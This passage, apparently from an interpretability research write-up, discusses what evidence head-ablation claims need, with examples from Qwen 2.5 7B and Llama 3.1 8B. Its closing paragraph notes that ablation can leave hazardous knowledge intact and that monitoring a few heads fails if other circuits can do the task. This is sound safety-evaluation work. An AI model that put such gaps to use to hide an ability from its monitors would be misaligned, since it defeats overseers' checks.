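| Stability | Helpful | Yes | No | Yes |
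| Sufficiency | No | Yes | No | Depends on the claim |
| Search for backups | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All subsets, or new masks | No | Yes | No | Depends on the claim |

When researchers only want a list of heads to study, a wrong entry does little harm beyond wasting some time. The fast search with 100 masks may be good enough for this, although it can miss redundant heads.

To explain a mechanism, researchers also have to show what the heads carry. In Qwen 2.5 7B, head L0H0 matters for sums with clock times. After Quirke ablated it, restoring its output on the prompt alone repaired 82% of the damage. He then copied its output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.21, but it rose by 1.34 in a control where both prompts used the same operation. The head therefore seems to carry something broader about the prompt than the instruction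 to add. None of the heads he tested this way clearly transferred an operation.

A developer who ablates heads to remove a capability needs to know how much of it remains and whether it can come back. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether the heads' effects add up or whether another search would find a different list. Llama 3.1 8B still solved 38% of the word problems without its five maths heads. Further training might restore more, because the remaining heads could adapt, as they may have done in Voita and colleagues' translation model. The developer should therefore also test whether retraining restores the capability.

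A safety claim needs the most evidence, because a mistake could leave a dangerous ability in place after developers believe they have removed it. For example, ablating the multiple-choice heads of the smaller Llama models lowered scores on hazardous knowledge but may have left the knowledge intact. The tests should therefore include written answers, varied wording and determined attempts to draw the ability out. If the claim is that monitoring a few heads would reveal when a model uses an ability, researchers also have to show that no other circuit can do the task without those heads.
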